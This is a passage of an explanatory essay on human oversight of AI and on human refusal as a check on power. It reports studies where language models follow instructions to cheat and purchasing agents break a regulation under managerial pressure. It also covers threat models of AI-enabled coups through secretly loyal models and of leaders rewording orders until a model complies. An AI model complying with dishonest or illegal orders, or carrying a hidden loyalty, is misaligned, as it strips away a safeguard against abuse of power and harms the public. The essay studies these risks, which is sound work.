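Article 14 addresses both ways an overseer can fail, but unevenly. The ability to override helps reviewers who already have doubts, if their employer lets them use it. Another article therefore requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For reviewers who trust the machine too much, the Act mainly relies on awareness, but the school students who read about ChatGPT's limits had that awareness too. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act makes the makers of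 AI systems responsible for raising awareness, although much automation bias comes from conditions the employer controls, such as workload.

### Is a human overseer worth requiring?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and to blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. He wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would also have a say before the system went into use.

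Other critics worry that human overseers make good systems worse. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on an argument that doctors too often override sound advice from AI. The article cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. It also says about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to the article, this tendency is strongest in highly trained experts. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher by itself.

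This objection gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose the invented reviewer, before any training, checks a better system that makes two errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 20. At the same rates, the reviewer would catch one error and wrongly reject 50 good outputs. The organisation would do better without the reviewer unless an error does far more harm than a wrong rejection.

Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only part of the job. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to bear responsibility, to explain a decision, or to treat those affected with dignity. They criticise laws that require a human without saying which of these purposes the human serves. A person refused asylum may reasonably want someone to hear an appeal, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. But this defence doesn't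 justify rules that promise accuracy, and it doesn't answer Green's worry about blame, because it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for an error they can't realistically detect.

The experiments support Green's doubts about untested oversight more than they support abolishing oversight. When the machine's advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, and an unsupervised system would have got all of those wrong. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm from rejecting good advice depends on the task, the error rate and the reviewer.

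An agency could gather the evidence Green demands by planting errors in a trial run before it puts a system into use, then measuring how many its reviewers catch and how many good outputs they reject. It could then repeat the trial with half of the reviewers, chosen at random, working under a manager who presses them to clear the queue. If the pressured reviewers caught far fewer errors than the rest, the agency would need to change how it manages reviewers, because more training about AI would not help.

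## Human refusal as a limit on power when machines can do the work

An organisation that replaces its human reviewers with a machine loses a check on errors, but it also loses people who could refuse an order from the top. A president who wants to jail opponents needs police to arrest them, prosecutors to charge them and guards to hold them, and any of these people might say no. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as "a crucial check on power" and warns that AI could remove it. Their argument runs as follows:

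1. Even dictators depend on others. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants run the state, and workers keep the economy going.
2. A leader therefore has to win over, pay or frighten enough of these people.
3. The risk of refusal discourages abuses before they start. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.
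4. AI systems that could do all this work might obey a single person, who would then need nobody else's agreement.

The last point is a forecast that assumes AI will outperform top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and that robots will be able to fully replace soldiers. The other three points are about people, and arithmetic and historical evidence show how far they are true.

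### The chance that someone refuses

Suppose an illegal plan needs all 20 people involved to agree, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one person refuses and the plan fails.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time, again with invented numbers.

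| Assumption | Chance that refusals stop the plan |
|---|---|
| All 20 must agree, and each refuses independently with a probability of 10% | 88% |
| The leader picks people who each refuse with a probability of only 1% | 18% |
| Refusals are correlated: usually 2% would refuse, but one time in five 42% would | 47% |
| All 20 always decide the same way | 10% |
| The plan can go ahead with any 15 of the 20 | 1% |
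| Machines that never refuse fill 15 of the 20 posts | 41% |
| Machines that never refuse fill 19 of the 20 posts | 10% |

All these figures assume that the leader can't replace people who refuse. A leader who can replace them would need to ask only about 22 people, on average, to find 20 who agree. Refusals would then delay the leader only a little. The loss of secrecy could matter more, because the people who refused would know about the plan and could warn others.

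In practice, people's decisions about whether to refuse are likely to be correlated, because members of the same unit have had the same training and hear the same justification from the same superior. This correlation makes it less likely that anyone refuses, but more likely that several do if one does. Asch's experiments suggest that a first dissenter can also make it easier for others to dissent. Several refusals together help when one would not be enough to stop a plan.

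Training people to refuse could matter more as machines take over more jobs. Suppose a course doubles each person's chance of refusing from 10% to 20%. The chance of at least one refusal then rises from 88% to 99% in a group of 20 people, and from 41% to 67% in a group of five.

### Orders that people refused, and what happened next

Forethought gives the Saturday Night Massacre as an example of refusal. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals helped cause a public outcry. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor and resigned the following August.

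In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and a military court sent him to prison. His army still took part in the crackdown, in which soldiers killed large numbers of civilians.

Refusal worked much better in Moscow in August 1991. Hardliners who had seized power from Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused. Other commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

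These cases suggest that the number of people who refuse matters less than whether the leader can manage without them. The plotters in Moscow had little time to find another unit, while the Chinese government had other generals. The few men who refused in the German police battalion could not stop the killing.

Famous cases of refusal can't show how much refusal usually limits a leader's power. People remember dramatic refusals, so these cases may exaggerate how often refusal succeeds. On the other hand, a leader who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order, and such decisions rarely leave a record.

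AI could weaken human refusal as a limit on power long before it replaced everyone who might refuse. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader with a small force of obedient machines might only need most human soldiers to stay in their barracks, a much smaller demand than firing on a crowd.

### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

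Machines weaken this check only if they refuse less often than people do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and machines directly. In one task, a person privately saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. In another, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

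For the die-roll task, 390 people wrote instructions for someone or something else to report on their behalf. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, whom they paid for following them, and to language models. Nearly all of the people and machines that received honest instructions followed them. The results differed when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible:

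- People carried out about 25% to 40% of these instructions across the two tasks.
- Machines carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.
- In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions for people and machines, so differences in wording don't explain it.

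Köbis and colleagues then tested three kinds of warning: a statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each one either in the operator's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The flat prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best, but someone has to write a separate prohibition for every task. It also offers little protection against a leader who controls the instructions and can delete it.

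The study also found that machines can make it easier to give a dishonest order. When people reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. Someone who wants a human subordinate to break a rule may have to say so, or at least hint at it, but the dial let people get the same result without describing what they wanted.

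These experiments involved small sums, and the percentages may not apply to current systems because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The people who refused had written instructions from a stranger and no superior beside them. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, with the experimenter in the room, only 35% refused. The gap between people and machines might therefore be smaller in an army, where people are under more pressure to obey.

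### AI agents under a manager

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve newer language models in a workplace with a chain of command. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Three suppliers charged about $3,000 but had no environmental certificate, while two certified suppliers charged more than $5,000. The assistant's standing instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000.

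When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and nothing else pushed the other way, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. Other conditions changed this:

- *A small fine.* Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. The fine was about the same as the extra cost of a certified supplier, so breaking the rule became the cheaper choice on average.
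- *A manager's permission.* The researchers combined each of the 12 models with four levels of penalty. When a manager had authorised staff to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of these 48 combinations.
- *A policy from the board.* When the board told staff to put cost first, five models complied at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine.
- *A deadline.* When an employee said the purchase was urgent and enforcement was weak, no model complied more than 9% of the time.

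An instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" helped, but under deadline pressure only one model returned to full compliance. Compliance among the others ranged from 0% to 45%.

In 96% of more than 6,700 violations, the models' replies mentioned the regulation but still recommended an uncertified supplier. Many of Milgram's participants likewise objected aloud but kept going. A company could therefore have someone check each purchase where the assistant mentions a rule and then recommends breaking it.

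Some of these violations may be less serious than they sound. In the tests of managers and boards, the instructions mentioned only that the state had "enacted" a regulation covering such purchases, which left room for reasonable doubt about whether certification was compulsory. Okamoto and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and many purchasing clerks might buy the cheaper toner if their manager said it was fine.

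A superior's rank seems to matter much less than explicit permission. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models role-play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, in which one character asked the other for something a model should refuse. The models complied 5.2% to 8.1% of the time when the lower-ranking character asked, and 7.4% to 11.5% when the higher-ranking one did. The gap for each model was between 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points, much smaller than the differences between versions of Milgram's experiment.

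The requests in the role-play, including one for a dirty joke, came from a standard collection of unsafe prompts. Developers train models to refuse many requests of this kind, whereas the purchasing rule existed only in the assistant's instructions. Trained refusals may therefore withstand authority better than rules in a prompt, although the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

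### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If people no longer do the work, developers could build machines that refuse some orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

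O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless someone has demonstrated that they reliably follow the law. Their case rests partly on the penalties that restrain human officials. A prison warden who illegally withholds a prisoner's medicine can face a lawsuit or prosecution. An AI system in the same job can't go to prison, and the main American statute for suing state officials applies only to a "person". If the state is also immune from lawsuits, as some states largely are, a prisoner who loses their sight because of the AI's decision might have no legal remedy. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want governments to check whether agents obey the law, even when someone tells them not to, before giving them any power.

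This proposal would deal with plainly illegal orders but not with harmful ones that are legal. Forethought warns that some steps towards a coup may be lawful, such as secretly training an AI system to be loyal to one person, and wants separate rules against them. A government that controls the legislature could also legalise an order before giving it. Many details remain open. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their views but does not present them as a consensus.

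Anthropic, which makes Claude, has gone further than the law requires. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It should also object openly and not undermine human oversight, so it may decline a task but should not pretend to do it or stop people from shutting it down.

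Two limits weaken this safeguard. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for an army could follow different rules. Anthropic can also rewrite the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is far too early to make it hard to amend, because it will need corrections. That seems right, but the rule against helping Anthropic seize power then depends on Anthropic's leaders choosing to keep it.

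### Who decides what a machine may refuse

Others think AI should do whatever its lawful users ask. On this view, voters and courts decide what a government may do, and neither a company nor its software should be able to veto a lawful policy. The same concern applies to officers who choose which lawful orders to follow. But a company that made such choices could take more power than any officer, because its choices would affect every copy of its model.

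This disagreement became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Both sides had a reasonable point. Military planners need to know that a system will work when they use it, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to defend the country. But "any lawful purpose" offers little protection when the government using the system also decides, at least at first, what is lawful. The dispute also showed how easily a customer can replace a supplier that refuses. Within days OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, although it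 said the agreement had similar limits.

### When a machine refuses wrongly

A machine that can refuse orders may refuse a proper one. An AI system that controls air defences might wrongly classify an incoming aircraft as civilian and refuse to fire. One that runs a benefits office might misread a new law and stop lawful payments. People make these mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. If copies of the same model fill every post, one error could stop all of them at once.

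Enemies could also exploit a machine's ability to refuse orders. If false evidence that a target is a hospital reliably makes a drone hold its fire, opponents will supply it. Leaders could exploit the same weakness to secure obedience. Forethought notes that an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an order is illegal, and that a leader could use AI to write a justification that gets it to comply. A human officer can at least check the situation by calling a colleague or looking outside.

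Leaders can also reword an order and try again. If a model refuses an illegal order 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a fresh copy of a model may not remember an earlier request, whereas a person who refused it probably would. Repeated attempts would be riskier if the leader couldn't erase the record of refusals and someone outside the chain of command saw it.

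Forethought suggests two arrangements that rely less on the machine's judgement. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still need the officers' cooperation. Alternatively, several people could be required to approve an order before a large group of weapons acts on it. Both arrangements restore some of the opportunities for human refusal that automation removes. They also slow an army down, so a government might abandon them in a war, when it would be most tempted to misuse its weapons.

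These arrangements would make training more important. An officer who approves hundreds of routine orders may stop reading them, much as automation bias leads reviewers to accept a machine's output. Armies could test these officers with exercises that mix unlawful orders with unusual but lawful ones.

### Staff at AI companies

The people who build AI systems can also refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive orders AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Today this would take extensive technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems took over the research, a few senior people could do it without telling anyone. Forethought therefore recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development and that several people review the code.

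On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some of the insiders it described thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

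Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse, but fewer outsiders would be able to see what the models can do. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The Axios report describes what AI company employees believe, not what they have refused to do. The students in Palermo showed how large the gap between belief and refusal can be. The employees may also find it hard to refuse for reasons the students didn't have. Many own shares in their company or think that a less careful rival would take the lead if their company stopped. Colleagues share these reasons, so their decisions are probably correlated.

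Employees of AI developers have only narrow legal protection if they report a danger or refuse to work. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An older state law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. But training a dangerous model is usually legal, so an engineer who refuses to continue may have no protection under either law.

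Companies could give such refusals more weight without waiting for new laws. A company could require separate approval from five named safety staff for every major training run, and promise its board to wait six months before replacing anyone who refuses. It could also record how often these staff object to runs that later prove safe, since a panel that objected to everything would soon lose its authority.
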